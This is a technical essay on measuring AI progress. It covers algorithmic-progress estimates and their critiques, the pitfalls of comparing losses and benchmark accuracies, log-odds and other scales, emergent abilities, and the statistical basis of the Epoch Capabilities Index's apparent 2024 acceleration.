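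The preferred version sets $E$ to zero, which is surprising given the previous tables. Ho and colleagues report that they could not estimate the floor well, and that including one changes the halving time only to 8.8 months. The halving time should be somewhat stable anyway, because the choice of scale largely cancels out of it. The check is also weaker than it looks, because the fitted floor was close to zero for all three datasets, so the result doesn't show how a floor of realistic size would affect the halving time.

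### Compute's share

Ho and colleagues used Shapley values, a method from game theory, to divide the credit between compute and algorithms. The method adds the improvements one at a time, in every possible order, and averages how much each one lowers the predicted perplexity. Averaging is necessary because an improvement's effect can depend on when it is added.

| Comparison | More parameters and data | Better algorithms |
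|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network (2012) → LSTM (2016) | 59% | 41% |
| Recurrent network (2012) → GPT-3 (2021) | 81% | 19% |
| Transformer (2018) → GPT-3 (2021) | 93% | 7% |

An LSTM is an improved recurrent network, and the transformer replaced both. Across all their comparisons, Ho and colleagues attribute 60–95% of the improvement to scaling and 5–40% to algorithms.

They also give a rougher split based on effective compute. Between 2014 and 2023, physical compute grew about a million-fold, and algorithmic progress was equivalent to a further 22,000-fold increase. On a log scale, algorithms account for 42% of the total gain. The two methods need not agree, partly because they compare different models. The choice of scale also matters, since for large improvements, replacing perplexity with its logarithm can change the Shapley shares for the same models.

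Ho and colleagues are cautious about the factor of 22,000 because no pair of models in their data shows a saving that large. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that the eight-month figure is mostly an artefact of a few older inventions becoming more valuable at larger scales.

### Whitfill's objection

The augmented law assumes that all developers have equally good algorithms at any given date. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, points out that this is hard to believe and could bias the result. Developers with better algorithms may choose to use different amounts of compute and data.

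If the developers with the best algorithms also use the most data, the regression attributes some of the algorithms' effect to data, so it overestimates the return to data and underestimates algorithmic progress. The opposite happens if developers with better algorithms use less data because they need less to compete. Whitfill thinks either is plausible. In simulations with a true rate of algorithmic progress of 45% a year, a correlation of 0.5 between data and unobserved algorithm quality produced an estimate of 16.5%, and a correlation of −0.5 produced 93%. The exact numbers depend on how much the simulation assumes algorithm quality varies between developers.

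The exponent on data, $\beta$, is evidence that the bias is large. Experiments that hold algorithms fixed, including the corrected fit by Besiroglu and colleagues, put $\beta$ at about 0.37, but Ho and colleagues estimate 0.04. The rate of algorithmic progress has $\beta$ in its denominator, so replacing 0.04 with 0.37 makes the logarithmic rate about nine times smaller, which would reduce progress from 2.7-fold a year to about 12% a year.

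Whitfill calls this a first-pass estimate, and part of the gap may come from a mismatch of scales. The 0.37 describes loss above a floor of 1.82, while the 0.04 comes from a model with no floor. Multiplying the 0.37 by the reducible share of the loss makes the two comparable. At a total loss of 2.5, that share is 27%, which gives 0.10 and shrinks the gap from ninefold to about 2.5-fold. This correction is rough, because Wikipedia text has a different floor from the text in the experiments, but it suggests that a ninefold error is closer to a worst case than to a best guess. Another explanation, from Ho and colleagues, is that most of their models lie in a range of compute where the data can't easily distinguish a steep law from a shallow one.

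Anson Ho, the lead author, has since written for Epoch AI that the objection is "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal". He still thinks progress of several times a year is likely, because other methods and case studies also suggest this. Whitfill proposes running experiments that vary compute or algorithms separately, or finding cases where something unrelated to algorithm quality changed a developer's compute.

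### Comparing losses between models

Loss is very regular within a single set of experiments. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) found that the scaling law holds even for models with 4 million parameters, which train in under an hour on one chip. But they saw no law when they tried only 4 combinations of training settings at each size, and they needed 256 to get an accurate one. Because small models are more sensitive to bad settings than large ones, careless tuning could exaggerate the benefit of compute and make the residual too small.

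Comparing models from different developers is harder, because the loss is an average per token and developers split text into tokens differently. If one tokenizer produces tokens of 4 characters on average and another produces tokens of 5, a model with a loss of 2.0 nats per token on the first predicts the text as well as a model with a loss of 2.5 on the second, since both have a loss of 0.5 nats per character. Reporting loss per character or per byte solves this problem, but most past results are reported as perplexity per token.

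Differences in evaluation can be as large as years of progress. Ho and colleagues estimate that a year of better algorithms lowers perplexity by about 10%. They also list changes that have nothing to do with better algorithms:

- Undoing some odd formatting in the Wikipedia test text lowered perplexity by about 10%.
- Switching from whole words to pieces of words lowered it by about 30% in one older model, equivalent to more than three years of progress.
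- Adding Wikipedia and other high-quality text to the training data of a 1.3-billion-parameter model, with the total amount of data unchanged, lowered it from 8.27 to 5.59, or nearly four years' worth.

Ho and colleagues expect most such differences to act as noise, and adding a term for vocabulary size changed their halving time only to 8.0 months. Treating the differences as noise is reasonable over a decade, because the total fall in perplexity was much larger than any of these effects, but over a year or two they could be much larger than the residual.

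Developers of current frontier models rarely publish a pretraining loss, let alone one measured on a shared text, so there is often nothing to compare. Pretraining loss also omits everything that happens after pretraining. A reasoning model has, by definition, the same pretraining loss as the base model it was trained from, even if it is much better at mathematics.

### From loss to performance on tasks

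Few people care about predicting Wikipedia for its own sake, so the usefulness of loss depends on how well it tracks other abilities. *LLMs on the Line* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer et al., 2025) found that how pretraining loss relates to loss on other tasks depends mainly on the training data. Model size, training settings, the tokenizer and even the basic architecture usually made little difference. Lourie, Cho and colleagues build on this result, which they call the perplexity-capability correspondence. Under this correspondence, two models that learned from the same data and have the same loss also have the same capabilities.

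The relationship between loss and task performance is still often irregular. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that performance improved smoothly and predictably with loss on only 18 of them (39%). On the others it jumped suddenly, went up and down, showed no trend, or got worse as the loss improved. The two findings are compatible, because models with equal losses can have equal scores even if the curve that connects loss to scores is irregular. But with an irregular curve, equal steps in loss are not equal steps in ability, and on tasks where models with lower loss score worse, loss ranks models in the wrong order.

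Some of the irregularity comes from the experiments. One test of yes-or-no questions showed no trend in a study whose models had similar losses, but a clearer trend in a study with a wider range of losses. Accuracy scores can add to the irregularity because they can't fall far below chance or rise above 100%.

The choice of test text also matters. The 2025 study plotted scores on a conversational question-answering test against loss for models trained on either C4 or RedPajama, two large text collections. At a given loss, the RedPajama models scored higher when loss was measured on C4, and the C4 models scored higher when it was measured on computer code. No test text is clearly neutral for comparing models trained on different data.

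This is a serious problem for growth accounting over several years, because developers have changed their training data enormously. They now filter web pages heavily, pay experts to write examples and use other models to generate text. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* suggests that these changes improve performance on benchmarks and in applications but probably don't improve perplexity. If so, a residual calculated from loss leaves out much of what better data contributed and everything post-training contributed. Ho's best guess for all of training, given in the Epoch AI article, is about tenfold a year, with an 80% range from 2-fold to 50-fold.

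## Benchmark accuracy and its log-odds

Developers publish benchmark scores with almost every release, usually as accuracy. Accuracy is easy to understand and closer than pretraining loss to what people want from a model. It is still a poor output index, because a one-percentage-point gain can mean very different things at different points on the scale.

### Floors and ceilings

Accuracy can't go below 0% or above 100%, so it can hide differences in ability between models that score at either limit. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* gives the example of the original GPT and GPT-2, which would both score 0% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, although GPT-2 is much more capable. Similarly, two models that get full marks on an easy test can differ a lot on harder ones.

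The usable range is often narrower than 0% to 100%. If each question has four options, random guessing scores about 25%, and mistakes in the answer key can keep even a perfect model below 100%. These mistakes are common in newly written questions. Few benchmarks are checked as thoroughly as the one in *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), which consists of questions that most people find easy. After a check that people could solve the questions, 251 groups remained, and an audit then removed 115 of them for ambiguity, wrong reference answers or similar faults.

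The level of a score also depends on how the designers choose questions. Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if at least one of a panel of leading models failed it at least once in four tries. If they had kept the easier questions too, every model would have scored higher.

### Right answers and wrong answers

Suppose accuracy rises from 50% to 60% in one year, and from 90% to 95% in a later year.

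| Improvement | Share right | Share wrong | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% → 60% | Grows 20% | Falls 20% | +0.41 |
| 90% → 95% | Grows 5.6% | Falls 50% | +0.75 |

Progress slowed sharply when measured by the share of right answers, but sped up when measured by the percentage decline in wrong ones. Either measure can be sensible, depending on how the model is used. Someone who wants to solve as many problems as possible gains less in the later year, while someone who pays a person to fix every mistake has their correction costs halved.

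The log-odds combine the two:

$$\Delta \ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \Delta \ln p - \Delta \ln(1-p)$$

The change in the log-odds is the logarithmic growth of the share right plus the logarithmic decline of the share wrong. This is 0.182 + 0.223 = 0.405 for the first improvement and 0.054 + 0.693 = 0.747 for the second. Almost all of the change comes from the growth in right answers when accuracy is near 0%, and from the decline in wrong ones when it is near 100%. The log-odds also have no floor or ceiling.

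### Correcting for guessing and label errors

The ordinary log-odds assume that a hopeless model gets 0% and a perfect one 100%. If guessing gives a score of $g$ and the highest attainable score is $c$, a model that knows the answers to a share $q$ of the questions will score $p = g + (c-g)\,q$. Solving for the log-odds of $q$ gives the corrected version:

$$\ln\frac{q}{1-q} = \ln\frac{p-g}{c-p}$$

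The correction matters most near the limits. On a four-option test, a rise from 30% to 35% adds 0.23 to the ordinary log-odds. With $g$ set to 25%, the same rise adds 0.77, because the model's margin over guessing doubles from 5 points to 10.

The value of $c$ matters just as much at the top. Here is the rise from 90% to 95% on the same test, under three assumptions about the answer key:

| Highest attainable score | Change in corrected log-odds |
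|---|---|
| 100% | +0.77 |
| 98% | +1.05 |
| 96% | +1.87 |

A 4% rate of label errors more than doubles the measured progress. The irreducible part of pretraining loss caused much the same problem. The guessing level is also uncertain, because a model that can rule out two of the four options will guess correctly half the time. Some of the accuracy above 25% therefore comes from better guessing rather than knowledge.

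One rough check on whether a real benchmark's log-odds are a sensible measure of ability is whether they rise with some other measure. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* used them to predict the logarithm of models' time horizons. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the log-odds explained 75% of the variation. The median across 18 benchmarks was 62%, and for a few, including the coding benchmark SWE-Bench Verified, the predictions were worse than using the average time horizon. So the transform often gives a reasonable index, but it can't correct for a benchmark that measures something other than ability.

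### One try or sixteen

Researchers can also make a saturated benchmark informative again by requiring more for a pass. Humanity's First Exam has 544 questions in 136 families, each made up of four close variants of the same task. Kelly and colleagues collected six answers to every question from each of 18 models. If $s$ of the six are right, the chance that four answers drawn at random are all right is

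$$\binom{s}{4}\Big/\binom{6}{4}$$

A model that gets five out of six answers right therefore scores only 33% on that question. Multiplying the results for the four variants gives the chance of 16 correct answers in a row.

The five best models answered 96–98% of questions correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% on the test of 16. The best, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, fell from 97.8% to 92.4%. If its errors had been independent, it would have scored about 70% ($0.978^{16}$). It did better because its errors were concentrated in a few questions that it usually got wrong.

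The stricter test changes the apparent rate of progress between successive models:

| Models | Test | Scores | Growth in accuracy | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 → 5.2 | One try | 85.7% → 93.4% | 9% | +0.86 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 → 5.2 | All 16 | 49.7% → 73.7% | 48% | +1.04 |
| GPT-6 Astra → GPT-6.2 Astra | One try | 96.8% → 97.8% | 1% | +0.38 |
| GPT-6 Astra → GPT-6.2 Astra | All 16 | 83.4% → 92.4% | 11% | +0.88 |

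For the Claude models, growth in accuracy is five times as high on the stricter test, but the change in log-odds is similar on both tests. For the OpenAI models, using log-odds narrows the gap between the tests but doesn't close it. The one-point gain on a single try is smaller than the margin of error on either score, which is about 1.5 points.

What a benchmark measures can change as scores rise, because models still miss only certain kinds of questions. About 73% of wrong answers on the exam were errors of visual perception, such as miscounting objects in a picture, so further gains will probably reflect better vision more than better reasoning.

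### ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small games without instructions, in which a model has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced it, defines the score for a completed level as

$$\left(\frac{\text{actions in the human baseline}}{\text{actions the model took}}\right)^2$$

The human baseline comes from people playing the game for the first time. A model that finishes a level with twice as many actions as the baseline scores 25% for that level, and an unfinished level scores zero. Later levels count for more than early ones.

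The designers squared the ratio to separate nearly human play from wasteful play. That is a good reason, but squaring also doubles the logarithmic growth rate of each level's score.

The best scores rose from near zero to the maximum within eight months. The figures below come from the launch paper, ARC Prize's *Results*, and ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The standard score of GPT-6.2 Astra comes instead from Mowshowitz (2026), *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

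| Date in 2026 | Model | Setup | Score | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | Standard | 0.5% | −5.3 |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Standard | 62.7% | 0.5 |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Adapted | 99.9% | 6.9 |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | Standard | 70.3% | 0.9 |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | Adapted | 100% | Undefined |

In the standard setup, a model can carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The adapted setup uses the provider's memory tools, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning between turns and condense long conversations. According to ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the tests, the standard setup compares all models under the same minimal conditions, while the adapted one shows how well a model performs with the features its developer built for it.

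Switching setups in September raised the log-odds by 6.4, more than the 5.8 gained on the standard setup since March. Better memory management is arguably a kind of algorithmic progress, but an analyst who compared the March score with the adapted score from September would attribute the whole difference to six months of progress, when more than half of it came from changing the setup for a single model. OpenAI had seen a smaller effect in July. Its *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* attributes GPT-5.6 Sol's earlier difficulties partly to a test setup that discarded the model's reasoning and cut off the oldest part of the conversation.

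The ceiling also hides progress that the test could measure. On the adapted setup, GPT-6 Astra used an average of 51.7% fewer actions per level than the human baseline. The scoring gives no credit for efficiency beyond 1.15 times the human level, so a later model that needed half as many actions as Astra would score about the same.

### Problems near the ends

The log-odds are undefined at 0% and 100%. A common remedy is to add half a right answer and half a wrong answer to the totals. A perfect score then has log-odds of 5.3 on a test with 100 questions and 7.6 on one with 1,000, so the result depends on the number of questions.

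Scores near 0% or 100% have finite log-odds, but small errors change those log-odds a great deal. On a 200-question test, going from 100 right answers to 101 adds 0.02 to the log-odds, while going from 198 to 199 adds 0.70. One lucky guess or one wrong label near the top can therefore look like a major advance.

GPT-6 Astra's adapted scores on ARC-AGI-3 show how serious this can be. When ARC Prize ran the model at several levels of reasoning effort, it scored 99.9% at "high" and 98.4% at the next level up, although more effort should, if anything, have raised the score. That drop of 1.5 percentage points is 2.8 in log-odds, the same as the gap between the best launch score of 0.5% and the 7.78% that GPT-5.6 reached in July.

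Using a benchmark only while scores are well away from both limits is safer, but frontier models may pass through that range quickly. On the Humanity's First Exam test of 16, a single update took Claude Fable from 50% to 74%. Covering several years would therefore require many benchmarks, joined end to end.

### Averages and mixed difficulty

A benchmark score is an average over many kinds of questions, and the log-odds of an average generally differ from the average of the log-odds. This can even change which model comes out ahead. On the Humanity's First Exam test of 16, GPT-6 Astra scored 83.4% and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon 80.5%. Kelly and colleagues also give scores for four categories of questions:

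| | Maths and algorithms | Reasoning and language | Spatial | Vision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 92.5% | 88.9% | 84.0% | 73.9% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 97.5% | 83.7% | 73.1% | 69.9% |

If we first take the log-odds of each category and then average them, weighting by the number of question families, GPT-6 Astra scores 1.73 and Gemini 4 Carbon scores 1.81. Gemini ranks higher because its 5-point lead in mathematics is close to the ceiling, where each point adds more to the log-odds. The overall scores are too uncertain to establish which model is better, but the choice of calculation is enough to reverse their ranking.

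Mixed difficulty can also create a false trend. Suppose half of a test's questions have a difficulty of −3 and the other half +3, and the log-odds of a right answer on each question equal the model's ability minus the question's difficulty. When ability rises from 0 to 1, the log-odds of the overall score rise by only 0.20, because the model already gets most of the easy questions right and still fails most of the hard ones. When ability rises from 3 to 4, they rise by 0.77, so steady progress would appear to have sped up almost fourfold.

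### Other curves

The logistic curve behind the log-odds is one of many S-shaped curves that could relate ability to accuracy. The probit uses the cumulative normal distribution instead. The complementary log-log transform, $\ln(-\ln(1-p))$, comes from an asymmetric curve that leaves 0% slowly and approaches 100% quickly. The table shows the size of several improvements on each scale, measured relative to the step from 50% to 60%.

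| Improvement | Accuracy | Log-odds | Probit | Complementary log-log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% → 10% | 0.9 | 5.9 | 4.1 | 8.4 |
| 50% → 60% | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 90% → 95% | 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.4 | 0.9 |
| 99% → 99.9% | 0.09 | 5.7 | 3.0 | 1.5 |

The step from 90% to 95% accuracy is larger than the step from 50% to 60% in log-odds and probits, but slightly smaller on the complementary log-log scale. So even when an analyst transforms raw accuracy, the choice of scale can determine whether progress appears to have sped up or slowed down.

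Benchmark data would rarely show whether the logistic or the normal curve fits better. With suitable units, the two never differ by more than about one percentage point, far less than the sampling error of most benchmarks. The progress they imply differs mainly in the tails, where one curve assigns almost twice as much progress as the other to the same improvement in accuracy.

The structure of a task sometimes favours a particular scale. If a model solves a problem whenever at least one of many independent attempts succeeds, the complementary log-log scale is natural. If every step has to succeed, the log-log scale is the natural choice. An earlier debate about sudden jumps in ability centred on tasks of this second kind.

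### Emergent abilities

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay et al., 2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller models. This worried safety researchers because a dangerous ability might appear in the same way. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that most of the jumps in ability came from how researchers scored the answers.

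Their argument starts with a loss per token that falls smoothly as a power of the number of parameters, $N$. The probability of getting one token right is then

$$p_1 = \exp\!\left(-(N/c)^{\alpha}\right), \qquad \alpha < 0$$

where $c$ is now just a constant. If an answer has $L$ tokens, all of them have to be right, and errors are independent, accuracy is about $p_1^L$. The expected number of wrong tokens is $L(1-p_1)$.

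Suppose an answer has five digits, with one token per digit, and $p_1$ rises from 20% to 40%, 60%, 80% and 100%. The expected number of wrong digits falls by one at each step, from 4 to 0, while accuracy goes from 0.03% to 1%, 8%, 33% and 100%. On a 1,000-question test, the model at 20% would probably score zero, which would make the later rise look even more sudden.

Schaeffer and colleagues checked this on the GPT-3 family, using multiplication of two-digit numbers and addition of four-digit numbers. When they scored each answer by the number of edits needed to correct it, the jumps in accuracy became smooth improvements. With a larger set of test questions, even the smallest models did better than chance on the original accuracy measure. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two metrics, neither of which gives partial credit.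 When they rescored some of the multiple-choice tasks using the probability that Google's LaMDA models assigned to each option, those jumps also disappeared.

Their model also implies a particular scale. Taking logarithms of $p_1^L$ twice gives

$$-\ln(-\ln p) = -\ln L - \alpha \ln(N/c)$$

On this scale, accuracy rises in a straight line with the logarithm of model size, and a longer answer only shifts the line down. The log-odds curve rises steeply while accuracy is low, then more gradually at a constant slope. An analyst who used log-odds for such a task would see progress slow even though the loss kept falling at a constant percentage rate.

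Raw accuracy produces a worse error. If the analyst estimated the effect of scale in percentage points from small models that get almost everything wrong, the residual would include most of the later jump in accuracy.

The smoother metric shows progress before that progress is useful, but it isn't always the more relevant metric. A customer who needs a correct invoice total gains nothing from four correct digits out of five.

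Some jumps may also be real. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a purpose-built retrieval task that a transformer can solve at a given difficulty only if it has a minimum number of layers. A survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), concludes that continuous metrics smooth out some jumps but not others. Models that differ only in their random starting values can split into two groups, one with the ability and one without. The average over many training runs may then rise gradually even though each run jumps.

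ARC-AGI-3 may be a current example of a jump that would remain under a gentler metric. It squares efficiency scores and gives unfinished levels zero, the kind of scoring that Schaeffer and colleagues warned about. But ARC Prize saw a nearly binary pattern in which frontier models generally play about as efficiently as people once they work out a game's rules, rather than solving the games inefficiently at first, as it had expected. If so, few completed levels have the intermediate efficiencies that squaring would distort.

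## Latent indices built from many benchmarks

Most benchmarks separate frontier models for only a few years, so a latent index pools many of them. The main example is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Its yearly gains have a clear meaning if all benchmarks follow the same curve, which critics doubt. This doubt matters most for the index's most striking result, an apparent doubling of the speed of AI progress in 2024.

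### Ability, difficulty and slope

The index uses the formula from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*:

$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b\,(C_m - D_b)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

- $C_m$ is the capability of model $m$, the number that the index reports.
- $D_b$ is the difficulty of benchmark $b$, meaning the capability at which a model scores 50%.
- $\alpha_b$ is the benchmark's slope, the amount that one unit of capability adds to the log-odds of the score.

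The link function $\sigma$ is the S-shaped logistic curve. This approach applies item response theory to whole benchmarks instead of individual questions, because question-level results are often unavailable.

A steep benchmark separates similar models well but soon becomes too easy. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares WeirdML, which asks models to write code for unusual machine-learning problems, with ARC-AGI, which consists of abstract puzzles. Both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes differ.

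| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at an ECI of 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at an ECI of 150 | 59% | 72% |
| Points needed to go from 20% to 80% | About 35 | About 13 |

The formula also lets us compare models that never took the same test. Suppose two benchmarks each have a slope of 0.1. On the older one, model A scores 50% and model B scores 88%, which puts B 20 points above A. On the newer one, B scores 12% and model C scores 50%, which puts C 20 points above B and 40 above A.

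In practice, the slopes also have to come from the data. If two models differ by 1 in log-odds on one benchmark and by 2 on another, the second benchmark has twice the slope. Linking any two benchmarks therefore depends on having several models with informative scores on both.

The 2025 paper used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, so about four-fifths of the possible model-benchmark pairs had no score. It estimated all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together by least squares, with a mild penalty on large values. Because the fit minimized errors in the scores rather than in their log-odds, a rise from 98% to 99% hardly affected the result.

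In November 2026 Epoch AI switched to a Bayesian version, which gives every capability a range of plausible values. According to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*, each model's score on a benchmark is its best under any setting. Epoch AI also rescales scores on the first version of FrontierMath, which had error rates of 40–43%. Without the correction, the formula would treat the faulty questions as very hard.

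Even with clean questions, a score near 0% or 100% measures ability imprecisely. In the simplified model of *A benchmark is a sensor*, a score of 50% on FrontierMath's hardest tier implies an ECI of 161.6 ± 0.75, while a score of 95% implies 176 ± 4.

### Shift and stretch

The scores do not determine the index's zero or unit. Adding the same number to every capability and difficulty leaves $C_m - D_b$ unchanged. Halving every capability and difficulty while doubling every slope leaves every predicted score unchanged.

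Analysts therefore fix both by convention. The 2025 paper set zero at the difficulty of WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, and gave that benchmark a slope of 1. On that scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 1.81 and GPT-5 scored 2.65. Epoch AI now fixes these two models at 130 and 150, so one unit on the old scale equals about 24 points on the new one.

Percentage growth in the ECI is therefore meaningless. Between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, the index grew 15% on the current scale and 46% on the old one. It would have grown 67% if Epoch AI had anchored the two models at 30 and 50.

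If the link function is right, "the ECI grew 10 points a year" is a meaningful statement, because each point adds the same amount to the log-odds on a given benchmark anywhere on the scale. A gain of 14 points, for example, would take a model from 50% to about 75% on WeirdML, or from 50% to about 95% on ARC-AGI. Epoch AI's *FAQ* describes the scale as linear, so that in theory a 10-point jump is equally "impressive" at 100 and at 140, but warns that other quantities may not be linear in the ECI. Time horizons, for instance, roughly doubled with every 5 points when the index launched.

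The two anchor models' scores are fixed, so they have no uncertainty, and every other model's interval describes its position relative to them. Each update refits all the data together, so a model's score can change even when the model hasn't. For example, Gemini 3 Pro had 154.0 points in Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* and 153.1 in September 2026.

### How fast the index has risen

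In the 2025 paper, scores rose by 0.55 units a year across successive models that set a new record on release, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.45 to 0.67. This is about 13 points a year on today's scale.

This average does not depend heavily on particular benchmarks. When some were repeatedly dropped at random, the median trend was 0.54 units a year. Models seemed 0.12 units more capable on benchmarks that developers report in their own announcements than on those they don't, a gap of about a fifth of a year's progress. Random splits of the benchmarks often produced gaps that large, so there was no clear sign that developers had inflated the index by training for particular tests.

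A single average may hide a change of pace, however. When the team fitted two straight lines and estimated from the data where they met, the break came in spring 2024. The slope was 0.352 units a year before the break and 0.689 after, a ratio of 1.95, just short of the twofold threshold the team had set for detecting an acceleration.

The method often finds accelerations that aren't there. On synthetic data with steady progress, it reported one 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the period covered. Even if the method never missed a real acceleration, a positive result should raise someone's confidence in one only from 50% to about 72% (1/1.38). The simulations varied the noise and the size of the acceleration, but did not test benchmarks that follow curves of different shapes.

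Later analyses found similar ratios. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* extended the data back to December 2021, with a warning that estimates from before 2023 are very uncertain. In September 2026, Epoch AI divided the models by type instead of by date. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, first appeared in September 2024.

| Analysis | Slower trend | Faster trend | Ratio |
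|---|---|---|---|
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, data from 2023 | 0.352 units a year (about 8 points) | 0.689 units a year (about 16 points) | 1.95 |
| *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated*, data from December 2021 | About 8 points a year | About 15 points a year | 1.9 |
| September 2026, by type of model | 6 points a year (other models) | 14 points a year (reasoning models) | 2.3 |

The 14-point trend has held up so far. Epoch AI's page on Alexander Barry, who leads its work on the index, lists mid-September 2026 scores of 166 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, 164 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 162 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The trend line, fitted to models released up to June, predicted 165.8 for that week. It predicts 168.8 for early December, with a 90% interval from 165 to 175.

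It is less clear that reasoning models caused the change. The 2024 break came about five months before the first of them. Epoch AI's table also shows an acceleration among the other models:

| Model without reasoning | Release | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 120.8–130.1 |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 126.5 | 122.1–128.9 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 137.6 | 134.9–139.4 |

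These models gained 0.3 points in the first year and 11 in the second, so their average of 6 points a year doesn't show that progress sped up. The flat first year may be an error, since the interval for GPT-4 is more than 9 points wide. If its true score was 121, for example, the first-year gain was over 5 points. The size of the acceleration depends heavily on such early scores because they determine the slower trend.

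The choice of breakpoint also affects the estimated change in slope, especially near the end of a series. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* summarises a similar calculation in Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026. The later slope is between 1.86 and 4.28 times the earlier one, depending on which earlier Claude model marks the break. Few benchmarks were hard enough to measure the new model precisely, so a single uncertain score strongly affected the highest of these estimates.

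If compute kept growing at the same rate and each tenfold increase kept adding the same number of points, growth accounting would attribute the whole acceleration from 6 to 14 points a year to the residual.

### Where the intervals come from

The objection to this result starts with the link function. Frederic Lord argued, in the context of school tests, that scores alone can't determine the intervals of an ability scale. The ECI sets those intervals by assuming that all benchmarks follow logistic curves that differ only in position and steepness.

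That is a strong assumption for a collection that includes science questions, abstract puzzles and long programming tasks. The logistic curve generally fits fairly well, but most benchmarks have too few scores to rule out somewhat different shapes.

The 2025 paper's appendix tests one alternative, a clipped line, in which scores rise in a straight line from 0% to 100% and stay flat on either side. It fitted about as well as the logistic curve ($R^2$ of 0.868 against 0.864), though the logistic fitted slightly better on two other measures. Under the logistic curve, however, a rise in score from 80% to 90% implies twice the capability gain of a rise from 50% to 60%, whereas the clipped line implies equal gains.

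The choice of curve can also affect how an index links benchmarks. Suppose only two models have useful scores on both an old benchmark and a new one. The first scores 90% on the old benchmark and 10% on the new one, and the second scores 95% and 20%. Suppose also that the frontier score took one year to rise from 20% to 90% on the old benchmark, and another year to do the same on the new one.

| | Logistic curve | Clipped line |
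|---|---|---|
| Gap between the models on the old benchmark | 0.75 in log-odds | 5 percentage points |
| Gap between the models on the new benchmark | 0.81 in log-odds | 10 percentage points |
| Steepness of the new benchmark relative to the old | 1.09 | 2 |
| Progress in the second year relative to the first | 0.92 | 0.5 |

The same scores imply that progress is nearly steady on one curve and slows by half on the other. The real index should be less sensitive to the choice of curve than this example, because it uses many overlapping models and benchmarks. But the models that connect an old benchmark to a harder one tend to score near the top of the first and the bottom of the second, where the curves differ most.

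The appendix doesn't repeat the search for a break with the clipped line. The index would probably still rise over the years, because the ranking of models would change little. It is unclear whether the rise would still speed up by a factor of two in 2024, but this would be fairly easy to check.

Education researchers call this kind of joining vertical scaling, and use it to follow children from one grade to the next with tests of increasing difficulty. The results can depend heavily on the method, as they did for the California Achievement Test, even though educational tests often have hundreds of questions and thousands of pupils. The ECI has only dozens of benchmarks and a few hundred models.

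AI researchers can run a new benchmark on any old model that is still available, an advantage over educational testers, who cannot retest a teenager as a first grader. This would help most with benchmarks on which both old and new models score far from 0% and 100%.

Informal impressions don't settle which intervals are right. In a version of the 2025 index with older data, the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was about 1.6 times as large as the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4, but many people found the later step less impressive. The paper suggests that the many releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5 made the improvement less noticeable, or that the sparse early data distorted the estimate.

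### Could the acceleration be an artefact?

Many new benchmarks appeared from 2024 onwards, at about the same time as the trend changed. They focus heavily on mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning. Critics calculate that benchmarks from 2024 or later are on average about 1.5 times as steep in the index as older ones.

Steeper benchmarks cause no error if the index estimates their slopes correctly. Suppose capability grows by 10 points a year, and each point adds 0.1 to the log-odds on old benchmarks and 0.15 on new ones. The log-odds rise by 1.0 a year on the old benchmarks and 1.5 on the new ones. Dividing by the correct slopes gives 10 points a year in both periods. But if the index put both slopes at 0.1, measured growth would jump from 10 to 15 points a year.

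An error in this direction is plausible because the original method's penalty on large values pulls steep slopes down. Without the penalty, the critics' ratio rises from 1.5 to about 2. By the arithmetic above, an increase of that size would cut a 1.95-fold acceleration to roughly 1.5-fold. The Bayesian version should handle this better because it estimates from the data how much slopes vary, but the 14-point trend predates it.

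To remove the acceleration completely, newer benchmarks would have to be about 2.9 times as steep as older ones (1.5 × 1.95). That is a large difference, but a possible one. If a model has to get all three steps of a task right, a small percentage improvement in each step raises the success rate by about three times that percentage. Long tasks of this kind also tend to follow a different curve from single questions, which would break the assumption that all benchmarks share the same curve shape.

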